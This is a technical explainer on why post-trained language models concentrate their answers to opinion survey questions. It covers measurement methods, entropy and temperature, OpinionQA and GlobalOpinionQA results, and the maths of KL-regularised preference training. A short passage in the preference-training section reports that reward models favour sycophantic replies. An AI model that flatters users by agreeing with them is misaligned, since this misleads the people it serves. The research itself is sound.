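# Narrowed Answer Distributions After Post-Training: Value Shift, Mode Collapse or Lost Calibration

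## How a language model's answers to a survey question form a distribution

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its reply to a survey question is one draw from those probabilities, so asking again may produce a different reply. Researchers who study the opinions in these models therefore look at the probabilities of all the options together, called the answer distribution, and often compare it with people's answers to the same question.

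Such studies repeatedly find that a model trained only to predict text usually spreads its probability over several options, but often puts nearly all of it on one after the further training that turns it into an assistant. This narrowing could mean that the model has adopted a value, that it has lost the ability to vary its answers, or that its probabilities no longer track anything.

A made-up poll question about some policy shows the pattern in numbers. The four options run in order from strong support to strong opposition.

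| Option | People | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Somewhat support | 0.20 | 0.25 | under 0.01 |
| Somewhat oppose | 0.15 | 0.20 | under 0.01 |
| Strongly oppose | 0.10 | 0.15 | under 0.01 |

In the human column, each respondent picks one option, and a share is the fraction of respondents who picked it. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) calculates human shares this way from Pew Research Center polls, using the pollsters' weights to correct for who happened to be in the sample. In the model columns, a share of 0.40 means that one model has a 40% chance of giving that answer on a single attempt. A person with firm views would also score close to 1.00 on one option if a pollster kept asking, so a narrow distribution is not a fault in itself.

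### Base models and post-training

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Developers first train a base model on a very large body of text to give the highest possible probability to the token that actually came next. All later training is post-training, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example replies to instructions. Preference training, whose best-known forms are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes replies that people or other models preferred more likely relative to ones they rejected. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raises the probability of replies that pass a test, such as correct answers to mathematics problems.

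Lambert illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. The post-trained Tülu 3 405B gave the name and the dates in office, then stopped.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that a base model's output should not be treated as an attempt at a correct answer, because training rewarded only plausible continuation. For example, a textbook may print a wrong answer after the word "Answer" to explain the mistake, and a good predictor of text has to allow for that. For an opinion question, the base model's 0.40 is therefore something like a forecast that about 40 per cent of the ways a document could continue pick "strongly support". The post-trained model's 0.99 is the probability that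 one assistant gives a particular reply. Some of the drop in spread may come solely from this difference in what the probabilities describe.

### Three ways to obtain an answer distribution

The cheapest way is to read off the probabilities of the option letters. The researcher prints the question with options A to D, and takes the log-probability ℓ that the model gives to each letter as the next token. Exponentiating these and dividing by their sum gives the distribution:

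pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

If the four letters have raw probabilities of 0.32, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12, the total is 0.80, and dividing each probability by 0.80 gives the base model's column in the table. Santurkar and colleagues used this method, leaving the "refused" option out of the sum and measuring it separately.

After the division, the distribution no longer shows how large the sum was. If a post-trained model opens nearly every reply with "Sure", the answer letters may share only a thousandth of the probability. The formula still scales that thousandth up to a full distribution, which describes almost none of the model's replies. Even when a letter is the most probable first token, it may not be the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could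 be C", where the "A" is only an article.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used 414 opinion questions to measure how often a model's most probable answer letter differed from the option it chose in its written reply. The two differed in 66.2 per cent of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3 per cent for the largest, with refusals accounting for much of the gap. When the prompt contained a sample answer, "C", the largest model's most probable letter was C about 85 per cent of the time, while its written replies were spread more evenly. The models date from 2023 and the mismatch became less common with size, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the same mismatch can still occur.

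A second approach is to ask the question many times and count the answers. If each reply is a single letter and the researcher doesn't change the sampling settings, each letter's share of the replies approaches its probability as the number of attempts grows. The standard error of a share p after N attempts is √(p(1−p)/N), so 100 attempts estimate the base model's 0.40 with a standard error of about 0.05, and will probably miss an option with a probability of 0.003. Free-text replies avoid the trouble with letters but have to be matched to the options. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, collected 100 replies per question and used another language model to match them. Its matches agreed with a human annotator's on 74 per cent of a test sample, and between 13 and 21 per cent of the base models' replies fitted no option.

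The remaining way is to ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option. The model then writes out four numbers, its stated distribution. This needs only one call, but the model is now describing a population instead of picking an answer. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) notes that even accurate percentages for one question don't show how one person's answers to several questions are related.

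Which of these a researcher can use depends on the model. Microsoft's documentation, as *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) quotes it, lists log-probabilities among the features that OpenAI's reasoning models do not support. Where a reasoning model does expose them, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, read the letters at the first token after the reasoning. By then the reasoning may have settled the matter. If it ends in favour of B, the letter B will have a probability near 1, however likely it was that the reasoning would go some other way. The full distribution is an average over possible chains of reasoning,

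P(answer) = Σᵣ P(r) · P(answer | r),

and the practical way to estimate it is to sample many of them.

### When the methods disagree

The three methods can give very different results for the same model. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models the bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities of the tokens for heads and tails were far from the stated bias. The models came much closer when they wrote out the percentages or produced 30 flips in one reply. Opinion questions showed the same pattern. The researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as members of various groups, and measured the share of probability that would have to move to match the groups' real answers. That share was 0.550 using letter probabilities, 0.278 using a run of 30 answers and 0.229 using the stated distribution. An even split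 over the options scored 0.363, so GPT-4 did worse than an even split by the first method and better by the other two.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) found a starker case in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. They asked the post-trained Llama-3.3-70B 300 times to name one destination for an air traveller leaving Indianapolis. At a low-randomness setting, every reply was Chicago O'Hare; at a higher one, 97 per cent were O'Hare and the rest were Chicago's other airport. When asked for percentages instead, the same model spread them over about 35 airports. Newer models show a milder gap between sampled and stated answers. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They report that most general-purpose models matched human data better when they stated a distribution than when the researchers sampled answers,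 while models fine-tuned on behavioural data tended to match it better when sampled.

This need not be a contradiction. A committed voter can quote the polls correctly and still give the same answer every time. The post-trained model in the table could likewise state 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent and reply "strongly support" on 99 attempts out of 100. But whether a distribution has narrowed does depend on the method used to measure it. Ahnert and colleagues ran eight methods on ten models, producing 32 million simulated answers, and found significant differences between methods throughout.

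A fair comparison of a base model with its post-trained version should therefore use the same method for both, but this is only partly possible. The two kinds of model need different prompt formats, so Grief-Albert and colleagues gave the base models an interview to continue and the post-trained models an instruction. They also had to use open-weight models, since the leading companies do not release their base models.

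### Entropy and temperature

Entropy puts a number on how spread out a distribution is:

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats (base-2 logarithms give bits, each worth about 0.69 nats). It is zero when one option has all the probability. With four options, it is highest when each has a probability of 0.25, at ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. For the human shares, the four terms (0.329, 0.322, 0.285 and 0.230) add up to about 1.17 nats. The base model's entropy is about 1.32 nats, and the post-trained model's is at most 0.07, however the remaining 0.01 of probability is divided among the other options. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy. This is about 3.2 for the human answers, 3.7 for the base model and barely more than one for the post-trained model.

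Entropy doesn't depend on which option has which probability. If the probabilities in the base model's column were reversed, so that "strongly oppose" had 0.40, the entropy would still be 1.32.

Temperature is a setting that changes the spread at the moment of sampling. The software divides each log-probability by a number T and renormalises, which for one-letter answers amounts to

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

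At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the formula squares each probability before renormalising, so the base model's 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 become 0.56, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.08. At T = 2 it takes square roots, giving 0.32, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.20. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely option approaches 1, and sampling at that limit is called greedy decoding. Using a temperature below 1 is one form of sharpening, which means raising every probability to the same power above 1 and renormalising. Sharpening makes the most likely option more probable and keeps the options in the same order.

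The temperature setting can change what a study finds. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) let models reason before answering, then compared their average answers with those of Americans in the World Values Survey. Under ordinary sampling, one Mistral model had a mean squared difference of 0.022 from Americans, about as large as the difference between some Western countries. Changing only the decoding method, to greedy decoding, raised the figure to 0.188. The largest difference between any two of the countries compared, Germany and Iran, was 0.069. Researchers cannot adjust the temperature on many recent models. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) counts 33 such models out of 205, including the GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 onward.

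### Three readings of the narrowing

In the example, entropy falls from 1.32 nats to less than 0.07. The value-shift reading is that post-training has changed which answers the model favours, by more than sharpening would, and that the change holds across wordings, formats and related questions. The mode-collapse reading is that the model has lost the ability to vary its outputs on any subject, even when a user asks for variety. The lost-calibration reading is that the model's probabilities no longer match the frequencies of anything, so a probability of 0.99 does not mean a 99 per cent chance of some stated event. More than one of these may be true of the same model. Grief-Albert and colleagues, for instance, leave open whether their post-trained models vary less because they answer as a single assistant character or because post-training simply lowered entropy.

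A model's answers can also differ from what its internal states represent. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six base models and their post-trained versions. The classifiers distinguished human-written from AI-written German texts well, but the models' own answers did not. Post-training made those answers worse on average, though it improved several models' answers about whether negated sentences were true. These tests concerned facts about texts rather than opinions, but the results are a reason not to treat a changed answer as proof of a changed view.

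Reporting only the average can make a change in spread look like a change in the favoured answer, while reporting only the entropy can hide a real change in the favoured answer. If the options are numbered from 1 to 4, the base model's average answer is 2.10. At a temperature of 0.5 it is 1.74, close to the human average of 1.80. A study that reported only averages would appear to show the model moving towards support for the policy and towards the public, although only the sampling temperature had changed. A post-trained model that puts 0.99 on "somewhat oppose" has entropy as low as that of the model in the table, so a study that reported only entropy would class both as cases of narrowing. But sharpening the base model's distribution cannot move "somewhat oppose" from third place to first, so post-training has changed this model's favoured answer as well as its spread.

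## What opinion surveys show about answers narrowing after post-training

The best-known evidence that post-training narrows opinion answers comes from OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Santurkar and colleagues drew from 15 Pew polls of Americans. The topics range from guns and abortion to automation and personal debt. The researchers put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability each model assigned to each answer letter with how often the American public, and 60 demographic groups within it, chose that answer.

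### Results from OpinionQA

Their similarity score treats the options as steps on a scale. It is based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability moves and how many steps it moves. For N ordered options, this equals the sum of the gaps between running totals,

W = Σₖ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, for k from 1 to N − 1,

where Pₖ and Qₖ are the two distributions' totals over the first k options. The similarity is 1 − W/(N − 1), so identical distributions score 1. In the made-up poll from the previous section, the base model's running totals differ from the people's by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, giving a similarity of 0.90. The post-trained model scores about 0.74. An even split over the four options would score 0.77, so a low score does not prove that a distribution is narrow.

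The table gives each model's average similarity to three political groups in OpinionQA.

| Model | Developer | Type | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande | AI21 | Base | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 |
| j1-jumbo | AI21 | Base | 0.796 | 0.814 | 0.792 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | AI21 | Post-trained | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 |
| ada | OpenAI | Base | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.798 |
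| davinci | OpenAI | Base | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| text-ada-001 | OpenAI | Post-trained | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.696 |
| text-davinci-001 | OpenAI | Post-trained | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.715 |
| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | Post-trained | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.767 |
| text-davinci-003 | OpenAI | Post-trained | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 |

OpenAI's post-trained models resembled all three groups less than its base models did. The base model ada was closer to conservatives than to liberals, while the post-trained text-davinci-003 was closer to liberals. Even the least typical of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the public as a whole than any of the nine models was.

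The newest model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option. For example, it put more than 99 per cent on approval of Joe Biden, while Democrats' opinions of him varied far more. Its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates more than the range of views within those groups.

These results don't cleanly compare models before and after post-training. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, which was not among the nine models tested, and text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002. A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean that a model's answers narrowed. Text-davinci-001 and text-ada-001 scored about as low with moderates as text-davinci-003, but the researchers single out text-davinci-003 for its sharpness.

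AI21's post-trained model hardly changed. It scored 0.804 with moderates, against 0.810 for j1-grande, and resembled much the same groups as the base models. AI21's method may have left the answer distribution largely intact. But Santurkar and colleagues warn that the companies' descriptions were incomplete and that j1-grande may itself have had some instruction tuning. If it did, the comparison would understate the effect of post-training.

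### Surveys from other countries

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They tested one Anthropic model, trained with RLHF and with feedback based on a written list of principles. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, whereas 41.2 per cent of Americans, 48.67 per cent of Turks and 83.08 per cent of Russians chose it.

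Some answers were less one-sided. On whether sex between unmarried adults is acceptable, the model put 67.3 per cent of its probability on "depends on the situation" and 0.8 per cent on "morally unacceptable". When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would answer, "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9 per cent, although only about 31 per cent of Russians chose it. The new prompt changed which answer was most likely, but most of the probability was still on a single answer.

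Newer models' answers also differ from human survey results when the models are asked to answer as a range of people. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) gave 640 personas to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, and found average gaps of 23 to 31 percentage points between the models' answers and human surveys on eight questions.

Durmus and colleagues also found that the amount of RLHF training had no strong effect on which countries' opinions a model's answers resembled. However, the distribution of answers can become narrower without moving closer to American or Russian opinion. The study shows that one post-trained model's answers were narrower than people's, but it did not include a base model, so it can't show how much of the difference came from post-training.

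### Advice on questions that divide people

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, replaced survey questions with requests for advice. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 short dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, a manager who fears layoffs as much as the rest of the team asks whether to admit or hide that fear. For each dilemma, ten people chose the action they thought was better. Each of 25 models gave advice on each dilemma 20 times in its own words, at a temperature of 1, and another language model matched the advice to one of the two actions. The researchers checked 100 matches by hand and agreed with all of them.

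The gap between models and people was largest where people were most divided. When the ten people split about evenly, the models still gave the same advice in more than 91 per cent of their 20 answers, on average. A model that chose at random would average about 59 per cent, because 20 coin flips rarely come out exactly even.

Models from different companies also tended to choose the same action. When the researchers took one answer from each of ten models, average agreement never fell below 83 per cent, compared with the 62 per cent that ten coin flips would produce. This agreement does not have to reflect shared values, since models also converge on questions unrelated to values. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, and 95 per cent of the answers were "oak".

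Ten people are a small sample. If 70 per cent of the public favoured one action, ten people would still split five to five about one time in ten. But a model that matched that public would choose the action only about 70 per cent of the time, so sampling error cannot explain a figure above 91 per cent.

The models did not always side with the majority either. When at least eight of the ten people agreed, even some of the strongest models recommended the other action in 15 to 20 per cent of cases. For example, nine out of ten people advised the frightened manager to hide the fear, while Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it.

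Taubenfeld and colleagues also reworded the questionnaire statements to describe the advice a model gives ("I recommend that ...") and had the models rate their agreement, as in a survey. All 25 scored in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the dilemmas that divided people. A consistent answer to a survey question may therefore poorly predict the same model's advice.

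The study compares models with people, not with base models. The models tended to hedge, so its instructions required them to commit to a single action. This reasonably approximates a user who insists on a recommendation, but it deliberately excludes replies in which an assistant sets out both sides.

### Several views in one answer

A model that gives the same reply every time has no spread across its answers, even if that reply describes four positions. A narrower distribution of answers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that each answer covers fewer views. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes distributional pluralism, where a model's answers match the spread of opinion in a population, from Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers the whole range of reasonable views.

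*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) argues that much of the reported loss of diversity in open-ended answers is a shift from variety across answers to variety within each answer. Post-training removes some variety by suppressing irrelevant and unhelpful material. It also makes answers longer, so one answer combines information that the base model would have spread over several. On this account, a user who asks a question once may see more views than before post-training, even though 100 answers to the same question would vary less.

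*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how many different views a model's answer includes. In the study, 1,208 people in the United States each answered three of 60 contested questions in their own words, voted on one another's statements, and rated how well the answers of eight models represented their own view. The researchers used the votes to sort participants into opinion groups, and counted a group's view as covered if its members gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

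On average, the models covered 0.39 of the views on a question. Covering just one view per question would have scored 0.169, so the answers generally presented more than one position but still left out most views. Counting a view as covered when any of the eight models covered it raised the score to 0.687. Models that pick the same side when told to choose can therefore differ in what they mention when free to discuss the question. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) also reports that coverage falls when the prompt reveals the user's own belief.

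Poole-Dayan and colleagues did not test base models, so their figures cannot show whether post-training reduced or increased coverage. Combining several views in one reply cannot explain most of the OpinionQA results, because each answer is a single option letter and usually expresses only one position. It could explain results on questions with an option like "depends on the situation", which Anthropic's model favoured when asked about sex outside marriage.

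### Whether letter probabilities create the narrowing

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA both rely on the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters, which can concentrate on one letter for reasons unrelated to opinion. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) gives an example from mathematics. The post-trained Gemma4-31B-it put 0.995 of its probability on one first token, while the base model spread its probability more widely. When the researchers forced the post-trained model to begin with less likely tokens, it still solved about as many problems.

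This is less of a concern for OpinionQA, where the letter is itself the answer. Before rescaling, Santurkar and colleagues checked how much of the total probability fell on the answer letters. It was at least 30 per cent on average and notably high for the post-trained models, so the 0.99 is unlikely to have come from rescaling a tiny share of the probability.

Even when a model puts a high share of its probability on the answer letters, the letters may not match what it would write. Refusals caused many of the mismatches that Wang and colleagues found. The smallest Llama 2 chat model refused 51.4 per cent of the questions in its written replies, while post-trained models had refusal rates as low as 1 or 2 per cent in OpinionQA's letter probabilities. These figures are not directly comparable because the models differ. But a researcher who reads only the letters can miss a refusal.

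Wang and colleagues found that written answers varied less than letters did in five of their six models, the opposite of what we would expect if letter probabilities exaggerated the narrowing. They asked each question ten times with the options in a different order and calculated the entropy of the chosen options. With the least restrictive prompt, the smallest Llama 2 model had an entropy of 1.19 by letters and 0.41 by written answers. Mixtral was the exception, at 0.52 and 0.68.

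Position bias probably explains some of the extra variation in the letter answers. A model that favours the letter A regardless of the option beside it will appear to change its opinion when the options are reordered. Frequent refusals also make the written answers look consistent. The experiment used greedy decoding, so it measured sensitivity to the order of the options, not the spread of repeated answers to one prompt. The results are evidence against the idea that letter answers simply exaggerate the narrowing, but they do not establish that written answers narrow after post-training.

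Telling a model to reply with a single letter does not always remove the mismatch. When Wang and colleagues did this with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the smallest Llama 2 model's letters and written answers still differed about half the time. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found much closer agreement between letter probabilities and 100 sampled answers per question in four other models, with an average similarity of 0.980, where 1 is a perfect match. Its prompts also included three worked examples that each ended in one letter, to hold the models to that format. The result supports using letter probabilities as a shortcut for counting one-letter answers in that set-up, but it is little evidence of what the models would write if they were free to explain themselves.

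### Narrowing in written answers

The most direct test compares base models with their own post-trained versions on free text. Grief-Albert and colleagues did this for three pairs, using 59 questions about economic issues from a Pew poll. They encouraged variety in the post-trained models by sampling them at a temperature of 1.5 and telling them to reflect the full range of American opinion. The table shows the share of probability that would have to move for each model's answers to match the public's.

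| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.237 | 0.447 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.236 | 0.290 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.253 | 0.429 |

An even split over the options would have scored 0.251, so all three post-trained models did worse than a model with no information about public opinion. In the made-up poll, the narrow post-trained model would score 0.44 on this measure, close to the results for Qwen and the larger Olmo model. But a spread-out distribution centred on the wrong options could also score 0.44, so the table alone does not prove narrowing.

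The post-trained models' replies were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' replies, measured by shared pairs of adjacent words. Different wording can express the same opinion, so this measures repetition of text more than agreement of views. Together with the survey errors, though, the similarity makes it unlikely that the narrowing appears only because answers were read from letter probabilities. The base models also did better on letter probabilities at every size of Qwen3 that the researchers tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

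Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, deliberately produced narrowing, which shows more directly that training on letters can affect written answers. They used two-option questions about everyday decisions, where each option represented one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism, and trained three models to prefer one side. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose that side on nearly all unseen questions early in their first pass through the training data. The effect was similarly strong on questions about work and family, which the training data did not include.

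The models also increasingly took the trained side when they answered in their own words, although every training question was multiple choice. Dierking and colleagues call this concentration on one perspective in ordinary use "default collapse". The two formats changed at different rates. Some partly trained versions no longer chose the opposing option when instructed to, but could still argue for it in free text, so a multiple-choice test at that stage would have overstated how much the model had lost. Real post-training combines many aims, so although the experiment shows what a one-sided signal can do, it does not show how strong such signals are in commercial models.

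### How much the effect varies

The size of the change differs between models even on the same test. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that the error rose by 0.21 in Qwen3-14B but by only 0.05 in the smaller Olmo model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar difference when models are asked to produce answers at random in stated proportions. The average error was higher in the post-trained version than in the base model, by 0.15 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5-7B. The base models were not reliable at the task either.

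Further training can even widen the spread of a model's answers. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared a model with two fine-tuned versions on 22 survey questions. The original model tended to concentrate its answers where people spread theirs across the scale. On one question about walking, 85 per cent of its simulated respondents chose "a few times a week". The fine-tuned versions gave answers with larger variances, closer to those of real respondents. But neither version reproduced the human distributions, and for each, a statistical test distinguished simulated from real answers on at least 21 of the 22 questions.

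## How preference training can both sharpen a distribution and shift it

Preference training can narrow a model's answers by favouring whichever answer was already most likely, which sharpens the distribution, or by favouring an answer for its content, which shifts it. Either could raise the probability of "strongly support" in the made-up poll from 0.40 to 0.99, but they would affect the probabilities of the other three options differently.

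### What preference training aims for

In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which reply people prefer. The reward model gives each reply a numerical reward. If developers then trained the language model only to maximize this reward, the optimal model would always give the highest-scoring reply. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this "distribution collapse" and treats it as a flaw in the objective itself.

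Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model as it stood before this stage. For one question, let pᵢ be the reference model's probability of answer i, rᵢ the answer's reward and qᵢ its probability after training. The aim is to find the values of qᵢ that maximise

Σᵢ qᵢ rᵢ − β Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence.

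Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, derive the solution with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each qᵢ is zero:

rᵢ − β ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) − β − λ = 0

The last two terms are the same for every answer, so they affect only the overall scale. Rearranging gives

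qᵢ = pᵢ exp(rᵢ / β) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ pⱼ exp(rⱼ / β)

The new probability is the old one multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference probability as the prior and exp(r/β) as the weight of the evidence. For any two answers, Z cancels:

ln(qᵢ / qⱼ) = ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) + (rᵢ − rⱼ) / β

The left side is the log-odds of answer i against answer j. Rewards affect it only through their difference divided by β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

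The formula describes where perfect training would end. Real training stops short of that point and may head elsewhere, so the formula shows what the objective favours but does not predict any particular model's probabilities.

### Three kinds of reward

If every answer earns the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for all of them and cancels, so the base model's probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15 don't change. Within any group of equally rewarded answers, the ratios between probabilities also stay the same. If raters liked both "support" options equally and disliked both "oppose" options, the total probability of support would rise, but "strongly support" would remain 1.6 times as likely as "somewhat support".

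Now suppose that an answer's reward rises with its log-probability under the reference model, so that rᵢ = α ln pᵢ for some positive α. The factor exp(rᵢ/β) becomes pᵢ^(α/β), and the optimum is

qᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1 + α/β)

This is pure sharpening, without any regard to what the answers say.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that human preferences partly reward text that is likely under the base model. Annotators tend to favour familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias, and a base model gives such text a high probability. They model the reward as a reply's true usefulness plus α times its log-probability under the base model. When several replies are equally useful, the most typical one therefore gets the highest reward.

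*Verbalized Sampling* tests this on 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The reply to which a base model gave a higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating, and the estimated α was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. A reply's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in log-probability between the two replies went from one standard deviation below average to one above. The paper also reports that five smaller base models gave the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one in about 52 to 62 percent of pairs, across four preference datasets.

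The matched pairs are the better evidence, since the preferred reply in an unmatched pair may be more probable because it is correct. But two equally correct replies can still differ in clarity or completeness. If clearer writing is also more probable, some of the estimated α reflects a preference for clarity.

With β at 0.1, an α of 0.57 would give an exponent of 6.7 and raise the probability of "strongly support" from 0.40 to about 0.95. This is only an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues' estimate of α can't be applied directly to a poll. They used the average log-probability per token over whole replies, while the formula uses a reply's total log-probability. Still, their estimate suggests that a mild bias among raters could cause a good deal of sharpening.

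Developers can also sharpen a model's distribution on purpose. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) compared training that rewarded success at a task with training that used the base model's log-probability as the reward. With 3-billion-parameter models, sharpening the distribution during sampling was sometimes competitive in accuracy with task-reward training, but training the model to sharpen was highly unstable. A model can thus improve at a task without a reward for the content of its answers.

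A reward for particular content, by contrast, adds to the log-odds of the favoured answers, however likely they were before. One example is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found that three public reward models of very different sizes favoured sycophantic replies on a similar share of prompts, so using a larger reward model did not by itself make this preference less common.

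### How a majority among raters becomes near-certainty

Rewards for content can be modest and still have a large effect. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider two replies, where a share s of raters prefers the first. They prove that RLHF and DPO, which have the same optimum, give the first reply a probability proportional to

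p · s^(1/β)

The exponent comes from how reward models learn. Training usually treats the difference in reward between two replies as the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. If a share s of raters prefer the first reply, the fitted difference is ln(s/(1−s)). Dividing this by β and exponentiating gives the raters' odds, s/(1−s), raised to the power 1/β.

Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which means that training raises the preference odds to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, 80 per cent of raters prefer one reply, 20 per cent prefer the other, and β is 0.1. The odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, and the trained model gives the majority's reply 99.9999 per cent of the time. This figure assumes that the reference model gave both replies equal probability. If it had given the majority's reply a probability of only 1 per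 cent, the trained model would still give that reply about 99.99 per cent of the time.

The result extends to several options if one set of rewards can account for all the raters' choices. In that case, s is the share of raters who favour an option most. If the raters were the people in the made-up poll, with shares of 0.55, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the optimum at a β of 0.1 would put a probability of about 0.99997 on "strongly support". The model would express one of the other views about three times in 100,000, although 45% of the raters hold one of them.

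Some exaggeration of the majority preference can be useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed in 37 per cent of cases in HH-RLHF, the preference dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. Amplifying the majority then cancels individual mistakes, as a vote would. This argument is weaker for opinion questions, where a minority answer is not an error.

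Their remedy is to split the KL penalty into two parts. One keeps the model close to the reference, with weight β, and the other rewards variety, with weight w. The optimum becomes p^(β/w) · s^(1/w), which is the ordinary RLHF optimum when w equals β. When w is 1, the raters' shares enter the formula unchanged. In practice, values of w between β and 1 worked best, because text quality fell when w was too high.

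The theorem is also limited in explaining survey results, because raters normally compare whole replies, not bare poll options. The share of raters who would have preferred "strongly support" is usually unknown, and the training data may not include the question at all. A model's answer then depends on how training on other comparisons generalises, which the formula does not cover.

### Whether such objectives are built to collapse

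GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that a concentrated distribution is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. If so, more computing power or better optimisation will not prevent it. They describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of β, the weight on the KL penalty. If two answers are equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 0.1, that value makes the better answer 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty changes the formula for the optimum, but common settings still produce a concentrated distribution.

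They also discuss equal rewards, which are normal when training on checkable tasks because every correct answer earns 1. The optimum then keeps the reference model's ratios between correct answers, whatever the value of β, so a correct answer that was rare compared with another stays rare. This preserves existing narrowness but should not add any.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. According to the formula, the two numbers should have kept their original ratio. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one of them, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. When the researchers raised the reward for the less likely number just enough to offset its lower starting probability, many runs kept the two nearly even. This correction is the opposite of typicality bias because it gives more reward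 to answers that are less likely under the reference model.

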